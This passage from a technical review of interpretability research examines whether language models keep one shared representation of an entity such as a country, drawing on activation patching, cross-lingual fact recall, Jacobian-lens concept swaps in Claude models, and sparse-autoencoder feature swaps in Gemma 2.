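Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (*When Meanings Meet*, 2026) found another reason for caution. They repeated the averaging test on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B with 256 pairs of concepts, and scored whole words, whereas Dumas and colleagues had scored first tokens. For most language pairs, the patched model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as the unpatched model translated the same word, even early in training.

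But Körner and colleagues inspected the outputs by hand and found that some of the gains were changes in word sense. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and averaging over languages that have separate words for the two changed the model's output from "avocado" to "attorney", the answer in the dataset. The patch also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" instead of translating it as "tower". In these cases the average removed an ambiguity specific to one language, which is consistent with a shared representation but is not evidence of better translation.

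Their results also suggest that a patch does not erase everything about the original word. When the donor and receiving prompts used the same pair of languages, accuracy with patching was no better than in normal translation, and often worse.

#### Asking in one language about an entity named in another

In studies of factual recall, researchers can also leave the entity unchanged and replace the request. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched the final token of English prompts into prompts in ten other languages. They studied XGLM and EuroLLM, which have the standard design described earlier, and mT5, which processes the prompt with one stack of layers and generates the answer with another.

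In one condition, both prompts asked for the same relation but about different subjects. For example, the donor prompt asked for the capital of France in English, and the receiving prompt asked for the capital of Germany in Russian. In EuroLLM, the patch could produce the English answer for the receiving prompt's subject ("Berlin" in Latin letters) in 63.5% of the Russian cases. It produced the donor's answer in Russian (the Russian word for Paris) in only 4.6%. When the patch produced "Berlin", the model had applied a request formed in English to a representation of Germany that it built while reading Russian.

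In another condition, the prompts had the same subject but different relations. A patch in the middle layers often changed the relation without changing the language, as it did in 61.7% of the Russian cases in EuroLLM. For example, a Russian prompt about France's official language produced the Russian word for Paris. Fierro and colleagues conclude that in XGLM and EuroLLM the relation reaches the final token first, then the output language, and then the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language reached it at about the same time.

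The shared representation doesn't work equally well in every language. In EuroLLM, the rate of English answers about the receiving subject ranged from 11.5% for Japanese to 75.7% for Korean. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models recalled facts better in other languages when the prompt gave the subject's name in English. If every language's name for a country led to the same representation, using the English name should make little difference.

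A common code is also a weaker finding than a shared variable, because two copies can use the same code. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied models trained separately, each on a single language. They used translated sentences to fit one rotation that aligned the English model's states with the German model's. When they patched a rotated state from the English model into the German model on a question about a capital, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. Since states can be compatible after a rotation even between models that share no representation, compatible states within a single model don't prove that it keeps only one representation.

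### What a middle-layer patch adds

Patching in the lowest layers is nearly the same as changing the word and, like any patching done before copies form, cannot show whether the model uses a shared variable or copies. Part of the 90–100% success rate in *Relation Before Entity* comes from such layers. Wang and Xu also exchanged subject states starting at layer 0, so it is less surprising that their results closely match those from changing the text.

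By the middle layers, the tokens after the name can already contain information about it. Chen and colleagues found that halfway through the network, the name's tokens and the later tokens each hold part of the change that a new name causes. A middle-layer patch at the name can fail because it doesn't change what the later tokens already hold. If it succeeds, then in the toy model's terms, the name's position still carries more than half of the weight for that question.

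This limits how much copies at other positions can contribute to the answer, but it doesn't show how many copies the patched vector itself may hold along different directions. The vector may also already contain Beijing and Chinese as attributes. Wang and Xu used donor prompts about a different relation, but their result doesn't rule this out, because a model that retrieves several facts about every country in its input would produce the same result.

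*Relation Before Entity* reports one switch layer for each model, pooled over countries, verbs and chemical elements. Measuring the switch layer separately for each question about the same entity could show whether the capital and language readouts take the country from its name at different layers, which the pooled result cannot show.

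## How much of a replacement carries over to another question

Chen and colleagues measured how much of a name change carries over by recording its internal effect in one question and adding it to the model's processing of another question about the same entity. This typically had about half the effect of using the new name in the second question. In some of the smaller models, most of that effect was a push towards the same answer regardless of the question.

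### Recording and moving the change

In the example of SLIB and JDeveloper, one receiving question is "What is the name of SLIB's developer?". The main version of the experiment takes the change from questions about a different fact, the programming language:

1. Run the model on two donor questions, such as "What is the programming language for SLIB?", and record the residual stream halfway through the layers.
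2. Replace SLIB with JDeveloper in both questions, run the model again, and subtract the first recording from the second. This gives the change that the new name caused at each position from the name onwards.
3. Average the changes from the two donor questions, giving more weight to the one whose final state is closer to the receiving question's. The questions differ in length, so stretch or compress the changes to fit.
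4. Run the receiving question with "SLIB" still in its text, add the change halfway through the layers, and let the later layers continue.
5. Put "JDeveloper" into the text of the receiving question, run the model normally, and compare the two results.

The SLIB example comes from an earlier set of questions with the same design. The main results cover 99 blocks from ZsRE, a public dataset of factual questions. Each block combines two kinds of fact with two replacements (the second replacement in the SLIB example is Apache Derby to OpenLayers), which makes four receiving questions per block and 396 in all. Chen and colleagues began with 35 blocks, then repeated the test with new entities on two more sets, one of 33 blocks and one of 31. They used a small and a larger model from each of three families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion).

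### Separating the common part from the specific part

The study scores each question by its answer contrast. For the developer question, this is the log probability of "Oracle Corporation" minus that of "Java". For the language question, the order is reversed. Both answers are true of JDeveloper, so the contrast tests whether the model gives the fact the question asks for. The contrast is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

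When JDeveloper replaces SLIB, the developer question's contrast changes by d1 and the language question's contrast changes by d2. As in the example with Beijing and Chinese, the specific part is s = (d1 + d2)/2 and the common part is h = (d1 − d2)/2. The common part pushes both questions towards Oracle if h is positive and towards Java if h is negative.

In this invented example, actually replacing the name moves the developer question 7 nats towards Oracle and the language question 3 nats towards Oracle, so d1 is +7 and d2 is −3. The table compares these values with three predictions.

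| Invented example | d1 | d2 | s | h | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real replacement | +7 | −3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Common part only | +5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Specific part only | +2 | +2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Pushing both questions 5 nats towards Oracle, regardless of what they ask, cuts the average error from 5 to 2, a 60% reduction. A prediction that gets the specific part exactly right but misses the common part removes none of the error, because the average error over such a pair always equals the larger of the errors in s and h. When the common part is much larger, as it usually was in this study, a good overall score can come from that part alone. In the original 35 blocks, with the questions as plain text, the specific part made up only 9–38% of the variance in the contrast changes.

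### How much of the error the added change removed

The next table gives the percentage of the no-change error that the added change removed. A value of 100% would be an exact match with the real replacement, and a negative value means the added change did worse than no change. Each cell lists the result for the original 35 blocks first, then the results for the sets of 33 and 31 blocks with new entities. The start marker is a special token that the Llama and Gemma software, but not Qwen's, puts before a text by default. The last column uses each family's default, which is plain text for Qwen and plain text with the marker for Llama and Gemma.

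| Model | All error, plain text | All error, with start marker | Error in specific part, default format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45, 42, 38 | not used | 9, 17, 22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49, 50, 40 | 57, 66, 57 | 8, 41, 18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22, 2, 18 | 68, 65, 58 | 36, 52, 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51, 42, 49 | not used | 50, 35, 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46, 49, 50 | 41, 51, 54 | 3, 26, 36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14, −6, 9 | 65, 69, 66 | 49, 57, 54 |

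The gap between overall and specific success is clearest in the small models on the original plain-text blocks. The added change cut the error in the common part by 58% in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 34% in Gemma. It cut the error in the specific part by only 9% in Qwen, and increased it by 11% in Llama and 10% in Gemma. In these three models, most of what carried over to the other question was therefore a preference for one of the two answers on both questions.

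The larger Qwen and Llama models did better on the specific part, but a simple bias could explain some of that. Replacing the name usually moves each question towards its own answer, so a tiny constant push that way would beat the no-change prediction in most blocks. Chen and colleagues calculated that such a push would have passed all four tests they had planned for this. The size of the improvement is better evidence. On the new entities, the correct change removed 34–36% of the specific error in these two models, while a change recorded from the block's other replacement removed between −9% and 5%.

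#### Failures on new entities

The two larger Qwen and Llama models passed every planned overall comparison on both sets of new entities, but the small models did not. On the second set, in plain text, the added change beat the no-change prediction in 22 of 31 blocks for Qwen, 21 for Llama and 20 for Gemma, and none of these counts was significant after correction for multiple tests. With so few blocks, the test would often miss a real advantage of this size, so these results don't settle whether the small models transfer anything reliably. On the first set, both Gemma models beat the no-change prediction in only 15 of 33 blocks, about what chance would produce.

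These sets also reuse nearly all the kinds of fact and question wordings from earlier sets, so they test whether the result holds for new entities but not for new kinds of question.

Some answers share a word with the entity's name, as "Apache Software Foundation" does with "Apache Derby", so a model could favour them without knowing the fact. Leaving out these questions changed the pooled scores by at most five percentage points, except for plain-text Gemma, whose scores fell to around zero.

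#### The missing start marker

Gemma's weak plain-text scores probably reflect how the researchers ran the model more than how it represents entities. Attention heads often put much of their attention on the first token, which is normally the start marker. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that this limits how much information mixes between positions, because attention on the marker brings in little from other words. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", the change disturbed the model's other states much more if the marker was missing.

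Gemma 2 also becomes a much worse language model without the marker. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. On Wikipedia articles, removing the marker raised perplexity from 8.05 to 57.14 in Gemma-2-2B and from 6.38 to 122.60 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity stayed at 9.07.

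When Chen and colleagues restored the marker, both Gemma models passed every comparison on all three sets of blocks. With JDeveloper or another new name in the text, Gemma-2-2B ranked a correct answer first on 91 of the 140 original questions, up from 42 without the marker. The marker also made the real replacement's effect larger, so the percentages with and without it have different baselines. Even so, the plain-text Gemma results are poor evidence about whether the model reuses an entity's representation, because the model could barely answer the questions.

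### Checking that the content matters

Adding any large vector to a model's state may change its answers, so a transfer experiment needs controls that add a vector of similar size with different content. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) moved the output of one attention head in Qwen2.5-7B from a prompt about adding times to a prompt about subtracting them. The log probability of the answer to the addition rose by 1.209, which without a control would suggest that the head had carried the instruction to add. But a state from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head had carried something general about the prompts rather than the operation.

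Models also differ in how much the effect of steering depends on using the intended vector. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers steered models with a vector for one task and with equally long vectors for other tasks. In Llama, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and the others ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544, and three of the others had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665.

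For the JDeveloper question, the matching control adds the change from Apache Derby to OpenLayers. In the original plain-text blocks, adding the change from a wrong replacement made the small models' predictions worse than adding no change. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average error was 2.87 nats with no change, 3.27 with the wrong replacement and 1.57 with the right one. The transferred change therefore depends on which entities the researchers swapped. This control cannot show whether the change also contains anything useful to a particular question, because a shift towards Oracle that is common to all questions would depend on the entity just as much.

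#### The same change in two questions

A donor question about programming languages might lead the model to prepare information on that topic at the entity's name. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues recorded changes from two neutral prompts, "Tell me about X." and "What do you know about X?". In plain text, these changes removed 39–45% of the overall error in the larger Qwen and Llama models, compared with 42–51% for donor questions about the other fact. Most of what carries over therefore does not depend on the donor prompt being about a specific fact.

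They then tested what the receiving question contributes. They averaged the changes from the two prompts and added this neutral change to both receiving questions, only at the entity's name. If the developer question then moves towards "Oracle Corporation" and the language question towards "Java", the difference must come from the questions, because the added change is identical.

This happened in all six models. The neutral change reduced the specific error in 60 to 83 of the 99 blocks, depending on the model. The average reduction ranged from 0.16 nats in Llama-3.2-1B to 1.69 nats in Qwen2.5-7B, or between 18% and 50% of the specific part that the models had to reproduce. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with random changes of the same size and with the neutral change for the block's other replacement. Neither reduced the specific error by more than 0.22 nats in any model.

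The result for Llama-3.2-1B is the least secure because it passed the tests planned for this experiment but not a stricter correction covering all 223 tests in the project. For the other five models, there is good evidence that one internal change can lead to different answers depending on the question. A loose association with the new entity cannot explain this by itself, since it would push both questions towards the same answer.

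Another comparison supports this. Chen and colleagues added the change in the donor's final output scores directly to the receiving question's scores, instead of adding the donor's internal change halfway through the network. When the donors were about the other fact, this removed 33% of the plain-text error in Llama-3.2-1B on the original blocks and close to none in the other small models. In the three larger models it increased the error by 12–28%. The donor's change already favours the donor's answer at the output, but when the change is added halfway through the network, the receiving question's later layers can still turn it into a different answer.

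That advantage is much smaller when the donor questions are about the same fact as the receiving question. Across all 99 blocks, switching to such donors narrowed the gap between the two methods from 0.55–5.05 nats to 0.20–0.90, except in plain-text Gemma, where it hardly changed. A planned test of the remaining gap failed in all six models. The gap was also larger for the wrong replacement than for the right one, which suggests that using the later layers helps partly because they weaken changes that don't fit.

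### Where the change travels

Changes transfer better at the entity's name than at the words after it. Chen and colleagues changed only the states at the name, halfway through the network, using either a change borrowed from questions about the other fact or the receiving question's own change. The borrowed change removed 28–54% of the error and the question's own change removed 32–58%. In each model, the borrowed change removed at least 85% as much error as the question's own. At the words after the name in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the borrowed change removed only 12% of the error, while the question's own change removed 34%.

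Much of what fails to transfer is therefore at the positions after the name, where the model has begun to combine the entity with the question. Less also transfers deeper in the network. In Gemma-2-9B, the borrowed changes at all positions removed 92% of the error when the researchers added them one-eighth of the way through the network, 69% at the halfway point and 13% at seven-eighths. With donors about the same fact, the figure at seven-eighths was still 69%.

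To trace how the answer picks up the new entity, Chen and colleagues changed the states at the name and then blocked some attention in all later layers. In one version, the positions where the model produces its answer could not attend to the name. In the other, they could not attend to the rest of the question, except for the first token and the last position before the answer. The table shows how much of the error reduction remained in each version.

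| Model | Attention to the name blocked | Attention to the other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 47% |

In Llama, the change reaches the answer positions almost entirely from the name. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happens soon after the halfway point. Blocking direct access to the name in the first half of the remaining layers left 14% of the effect, while blocking it in the second half left 95%. In Gemma, more than half of the effect remains without direct access to the name, so the change must also reach the answer positions through other words. A researcher who looked only at the name in Gemma would miss those later copies. In Qwen, both routes seem to be necessary, because blocking either one removes most of the effect.

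Blocking attention also disturbs the model, which makes Qwen's pattern harder to interpret. Even without a new entity, blocking the name shifted the answer contrast by 3.9 nats in Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.0–1.7 nats in the other five models. Only the two Llama models passed the planned test of whether blocking the name does more damage than blocking the other words.

### When the model writes its own answer

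All of these scores come from answers that the researchers supplied, such as "Oracle Corporation". They measured the probability of each token given the correct tokens before it, although the model usually wouldn't have started its answer that way. In plain text, the typical combined probability of the listed answers was around one in 40,000 for Llama-3.2-1B.

Chen and colleagues therefore also let each model write up to 16 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. They added a single recording of the change, made before any answer tokens, and compared the output with what the model wrote when the new name was in the text. The two outputs were identical in 18% of cases for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5% for Llama-3.2-1B, 10% for Llama-3.1-8B, 17% for Gemma-2-2B and 23% for Gemma-2-9B.

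Exact match is a strict standard, since one different word counts as a failure even if the fact is right. A looser check used only the questions that the model answered correctly when the new name was in the text. These were just 11–39% of the total, because many of the facts are obscure. For these questions, the added change produced a correct answer 81% of the time in Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 31% for the unedited question. In Llama-3.2-1B it made almost no difference (28% compared with 27%).

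The first token of the answer transferred much better. With the added change, the model's top choice for that token was the same as after a real replacement in 77–89% of cases, compared with 13–44% for the unedited question. The average error on the supplied answers differed by no more than 0.06 nats when Chen and colleagues overwrote the states at the name, as in Wang and Xu's whole-state swaps, instead of adding a change to them.

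### What partial transfer implies

A replacement could remove only half of the error even if the model used a single shared variable at the name, because other positions may have started to use that variable before the researcher added the change. Removing half of the error is therefore not evidence that the model shares half of its entity representation between questions and duplicates the rest. The strong transfer at the name and weak transfer after it are consistent with a shared variable, but also with a model that has already looked up both "Oracle Corporation" and "Java" at the name and later retrieves the one that answers the question.

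The study shows that some of the content at an entity's name is reusable and that the receiving question helps determine how the model interprets it. How much of a good transfer score reflects this depends on the model. In Gemma-2-9B with its start marker, the added change removed about half or more of the specific error and two-thirds of the total error. In Llama-3.1-8B with the marker, it removed 41% of the total error on the original blocks but only 3% of the specific error. Without separate scores for the two parts, both models would appear to have reused knowledge about the new entity, even though nearly all of Llama's measured success on those blocks came from a common shift.

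## Swapping a single concept direction across many questions

Chen and colleagues moved everything that a new name changes in the model's state, whereas the France-to-China swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* changes only two concept directions. If such a small edit switches the answer to every question about a country, the computations behind those answers must all depend on something along those two directions.

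### Where the directions come from

Gurnee and colleagues find the directions with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. The method measures how a small change to the state at one position in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at that position and every later one. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. The Jacobian matrix is a table of slopes that records how much each number in the final state moves per unit change in each number in the middle-layer state.

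The table for a single prompt mixes two things. In "the capital of France is", a nudge towards France may mainly make "Paris" more likely, because that is how this prompt uses the country. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. What remains is the typical effect of a state on the words the model produces, now or later in the text. The direction for France at a given layer is

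v_France = Jᵀ u_France

where J is the averaged table and u_France is the list of weights that turns the final state into a score for "France". According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), this is the direction in which a small step raises the average score for the word fastest.

The lens is therefore designed to find the direction that makes the model say "France", which may not be the direction the model uses to look up a capital. The lens is also an approximation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat it as the best linear description of what small changes do, and analyse its bias when researchers apply it more widely. A swap is a large change, so only an experiment can show whether it works.

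In all three Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues tested, swaps along directions from the Jacobian lens changed the answer more often than swaps along directions from two simpler methods. One of these, the logit lens, leaves out J and uses u_France itself at every layer. But the Jacobian lens has directions only for words that are a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

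### How the swap works

The swap treats the state h at each position as some amount of v_France, some amount of v_China and a remainder at right angles to both. If c is the pair of amounts, the new state is

h + V(swap(c) − c)

where V holds the two directions side by side and swap(c) exchanges the two amounts. If c is (5, 1), then swap(c) is (1, 5) and the difference is (−4, 4). The edit subtracts four units of v_France, adds four units of v_China and leaves the remainder alone.

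The two directions usually overlap, so the researchers have to solve for the amounts of both at once. Let v_France be (1, 0) and v_China be (0.6, 0.8). A state with five units of v_France and one of v_China is (5.6, 0.8). Its projection onto v_China alone is 4, because the five units of v_France add 3 to the one unit of v_China. Solving for both gives 5 and 1, and swapping these amounts turns the state into (4, 4).

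Multiplied out, the edit is always

(amount of France − amount of China) × (v_China − v_France)

Anything the two directions have in common cancels, so the swap should preserve the information that the word is a country. The researchers can apply the same edit at every position because the formula gives an edit of zero where the state contains neither country. Repeating the exchange at the next layer would restore France, which is presumably why they clamp the swap across the band of layers.

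### One swap and sixteen kinds of question

The systematic test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four entities and four kinds of question in each category. Any of the four entities could replace any of the other three, which gives 12 pairs per question and 192 trials in total. A trial succeeded if the new entity's answer became the model's top answer.

That happened in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40%, but the success rate varied widely by category. Swaps succeeded in 42 of the 48 country trials and in none of the number-word trials. The other 34 successes came from the 96 trials on months and animals, with a higher success rate for months. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original entity's answer, and the new entity's answer often appeared lower in its ranking.

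Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successful trials to 101, or 53%. In the example above, the double-strength edit subtracts eight units of France and adds eight of China, leaving −3 units of France and 9 of China. This goes well beyond an exchange, so the extra successes are weaker evidence about what the model does with the states it normally produces.

#### Do all four answers change together?

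If the model uses one shared variable for a country, one swap should change all four answers about it. Gurnee and colleagues report how many country trials succeeded in total, but not for how many pairs of countries every answer changed. There were 12 pairs and six failures, so all four answers changed for between six and ten pairs. The number is six if each failure was in a different pair, and ten if all the failures were in just two pairs.

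If swaps succeeded independently on each question 87.5% of the time, they would work on all four questions for 0.875⁴ = 59% of pairs, or about seven. That is within the possible range, so the total doesn't show whether the four answers depend on one another. It does show that at least half of the country swaps worked on every question.

#### Why weakly represented concepts fail

The best predictor of a swap's success was how strongly the original concept was present beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues measure this as workspace loading, the cosine similarity between the model's state and the concept's direction, averaged over the positions of the entity and the answer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

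The swap formula explains part of this. If a state contains only half a unit of "three" and none of "five", exchanging the two amounts hardly changes the state, so a failed swap at low loading is weak evidence about how the model handles numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low loading of number words. The model may compute with small numbers without using lens directions, or it may represent "three" along a different direction from the one that makes it output "three". In the second case, the model could have a shared variable that the lens does not detect, so the failures on numbers, months and animals are not evidence for separate copies.

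### Questions with an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped concepts that the model had to infer, whereas the prompts in the tests so far named the entity. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, the model has to infer that the animal is a spider. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changed the answer to 6.

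They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap made the new answer the first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The method can also be extended to names of several tokens. The researchers collect passages that lead up to a name and find the direction that best distinguishes the model's states there from its states before other words. They use this direction instead of one computed from the Jacobian. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but after the researchers swapped the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven direction, it answered "German". Swapping the directions for the first token of each name did not have this effect. Some failures in the main tests may therefore be due to the one-token limit rather than how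 the model stores the concept.

### Testing for a second copy outside the lens directions

A concept may also be present in the rest of the state. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens. For China, this would mean averaging the model's states over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracting the average for all concepts. They split each resulting vector into two parts, a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the vector's variance.

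They then swapped each part separately in 90 two-step questions.

| What they swapped | Trials in which the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the original concept's lens amounts clamped | 6% |

The small lens part did more than twice as well as the much larger remainder. In the last row, the researchers clamped the original concept's lens directions to their values in an unedited run, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared. The clamp should have made little difference if the model computed the answer directly from a second copy in the remainder. The remainder seems to change the answer mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept along the lens directions, which the clamp prevents. This suggests that the remainder is an earlier stage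 of the same route, not an independent copy.

The result was cleaner in a similar experiment, where the model had to think of an item in a category and then name it. Swapping the remainder brought the new item into the model's top five answers in only 5% of trials, and in no trials with the clamp.

This test could still miss a weaker second copy. The clamp keeps the original concept in place, so it competes with whatever the researchers insert. A copy with less than half of the weight would always be outweighed, and the 6% counts only changes in the first choice.

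#### When the prompt names the country

The clamp results concern concepts that the model inferred, and may not apply to a country named in the prompt. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. Anthropic therefore lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not need these representations.

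Completing "The capital of France is" requires recalling a simple fact. If the model handles this prompt like the multiple-choice questions, it can produce "Paris" without the lens directions, even though inserting China along them produces "Beijing". That is the pattern of an OR gate, which would fit backup copies better than a single shared variable. The evidence is indirect, because removing the lens directions did reduce performance on open-ended trivia questions. A direct test would remove only France's direction from the prompts used in the 48 country trials.

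An experiment with blended names supports the idea that a country is represented both along the lens directions and outside them. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of the starting vectors of two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the blend. In early layers, the state reflected the mixture. About halfway through the network, the part along the lens directions had usually settled on one country, while the rest of the state was often still between the two. Some layers later, both parts had settled.

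### The "Frenchness" objection

Anthropic published responses to the paper from outside researchers, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Much of the commentary concerns whether language models could be conscious, but one contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, examines whether the swaps change an intermediate step.

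A model completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" might never identify France as a step towards the answer. It could reach "Paris" by adding a general "Frenchness", suggested by champagne, to the information that the prompt asks for a capital. The direction for "France" would then contain Frenchness plus something marking it as a country, and swapping it for the direction for "China" would replace Frenchness with Chineseness, producing "Beijing". Alternatively, the directions for "France" and "Paris" might be similar, so that swapping one country for another partly swaps their capitals too.

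Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concepts (spider and ant) or the answers (8 and 6) at different layers, to test whether the intermediate swap worked only because it also swapped the representations of the answers. If so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Among the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

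Nanda finds this persuasive and considers the Frenchness explanation unlikely. If "France" and "Paris" worked only through a shared component, swapping either should be about equally effective in the middle layers, but the intermediate swap had a larger effect there. This result is a median, so individual cases may differ, and Nanda found some exceptions in a different model.

#### The replication on Qwen

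Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts and repeated several of the experiments with new questions suited to that model. Tests of whether the lens could find a concept across languages or behind a typing error gave results like those on Claude. Swapping the item that the model had chosen to name had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being less capable.

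On the two-step factual questions, which are the most relevant here, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better, though only slightly on some prompts. Nanda attributes this to the questions Qwen could answer, which were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose representations are linearly related. The Frenchness explanation may be correct for such questions. The timing result therefore supports a separate intermediate step in Claude, but it doesn't show that every model uses one for every question.

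#### A case that association cannot explain

Arithmetic is a sharper test because a number has no fixed associate comparable to Paris for France. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the problem "(4+17)*2+7=". On the way to 49, the model represents 21 and then 42 along lens directions. The researchers swapped in 63 for each of these intermediate values in turn.

- With 63 in place of 42, the model's answer became 70, which is 63 + 7.
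- With 63 in place of 21, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.

The later layers must have carried out the remaining operations on the number they received, because a general push towards 63 and related numbers could not explain both results. In the same problem, swapping the direction for 17 or for 4 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to use a representation of these numbers that the lens does not capture. This fits the failures with number words and shows that the lens can find a concept at one stage of a computation and miss it at another.

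Neither this test nor the timing control measures how many copies of the country's representation the model has. A model with a separate copy for each question would also use those copies before the answer appeared.

### Copies written in the same direction

A swap at every position and over a band of layers changes every copy of France that lies along v_France. There are plausibly several such copies, because some attention heads are particularly good at carrying lens directions from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the middle layers that do this most strongly and faithfully, then disabled them. In the layers where this had the most effect, only 67% of the 25 strongest lens words at a position stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when the same number of random heads were disabled. The model therefore passes concepts between positions as lens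 directions.

The model's weights also suggest that many components use the format, as a shared variable would require. In the middle layers, MLP blocks respond roughly ten times as strongly to a lens direction as to a random direction. But this measurement treats each direction in isolation and doesn't trace France from one position to the capital and language readouts.

In most of the country-swap trials, no copy along an unrelated direction was strong enough to preserve the old answer. The copies that determine the answers, however many there are, must therefore lie at least partly along the same direction. Counting them would require swaps at one position at a time, such as only at "France" or only at the last word of the prompt.

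### Country and relation components in Gemma

In an earlier study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) made similar swaps with groups of features instead of single directions. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. They studied Gemma 2 2B on the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries.

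To find the features for a country, Deng and colleagues took the most active features at each token of a prompt and linked those in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together. They discarded features that are active in more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining groups included one for the country and one for the relation, meaning the kind of fact requested. The strongest China groups from the capital and currency prompts were identical. They kept only the features that appeared for all three relations in the final China component.

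To replace China with Nigeria, they set the China features to zero and raised the Nigeria features. They could also replace the relation, or both at once. Replacing both made a question about China's capital produce "English", the language of Nigeria. They took the features from one wording and tested the swaps on another. The columns in the table show the kind of fact the model should give after the swap.

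| Replaced component | Capital | Currency | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Relation | 100% | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| Both | 100% | 77% | 93% | 90% |

These high success rates limit joint success much more tightly than the Claude results do. Country swaps failed on 2%, 7% and 4% of trials for the three relations. If the rates cover the same pairs of countries, at most 13% of pairs failed on at least one question, so the swap changed all three answers for at least 87% of pairs.

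When Deng and colleagues zeroed the China features in a question about China's capital, without adding another country's, the model's top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. These are still capitals, so the request for a capital does not depend on the country's features.

These results show that features common to all three questions are enough to redirect the answers, so question-specific features for the country seem unnecessary. However, they don't show that the model has a single shared variable. A component contains features from many layers, and most country components begin in the first layer, so the swap starts before separate copies could have formed.

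The method may also remove evidence of other copies. At each layer, Deng and colleagues replaced the model's state with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, edited to contain the new features. The reconstruction is never perfect, so if part of France's representation lies in what the autoencoder misses, the intervention deletes that part too, and that part can no longer keep the model's answer from changing.

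## Does the patch carry the entity or its stored answers?

Deng and colleagues' country swaps begin in the first layer, before Gemma can have retrieved much about the country. Most patches act later, when the state at "China" may already hold Beijing, Chinese and Asia as stored attributes. Such a patch can change every answer even if no later computation uses a representation of China itself. How much this matters for a given experiment depends on when the model retrieves the attributes and whether the tested answers rely on them.

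### Evidence for early lookup

Much of the later work on factual recall builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each. At every layer, they converted the state at the last token of the subject's name into scores for tokens, took the 50 highest-scoring ones, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. The best of the name's starting vectors averaged only 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J, so the model adds many of these tokens as it runs, mostly through the early MLP blocks.

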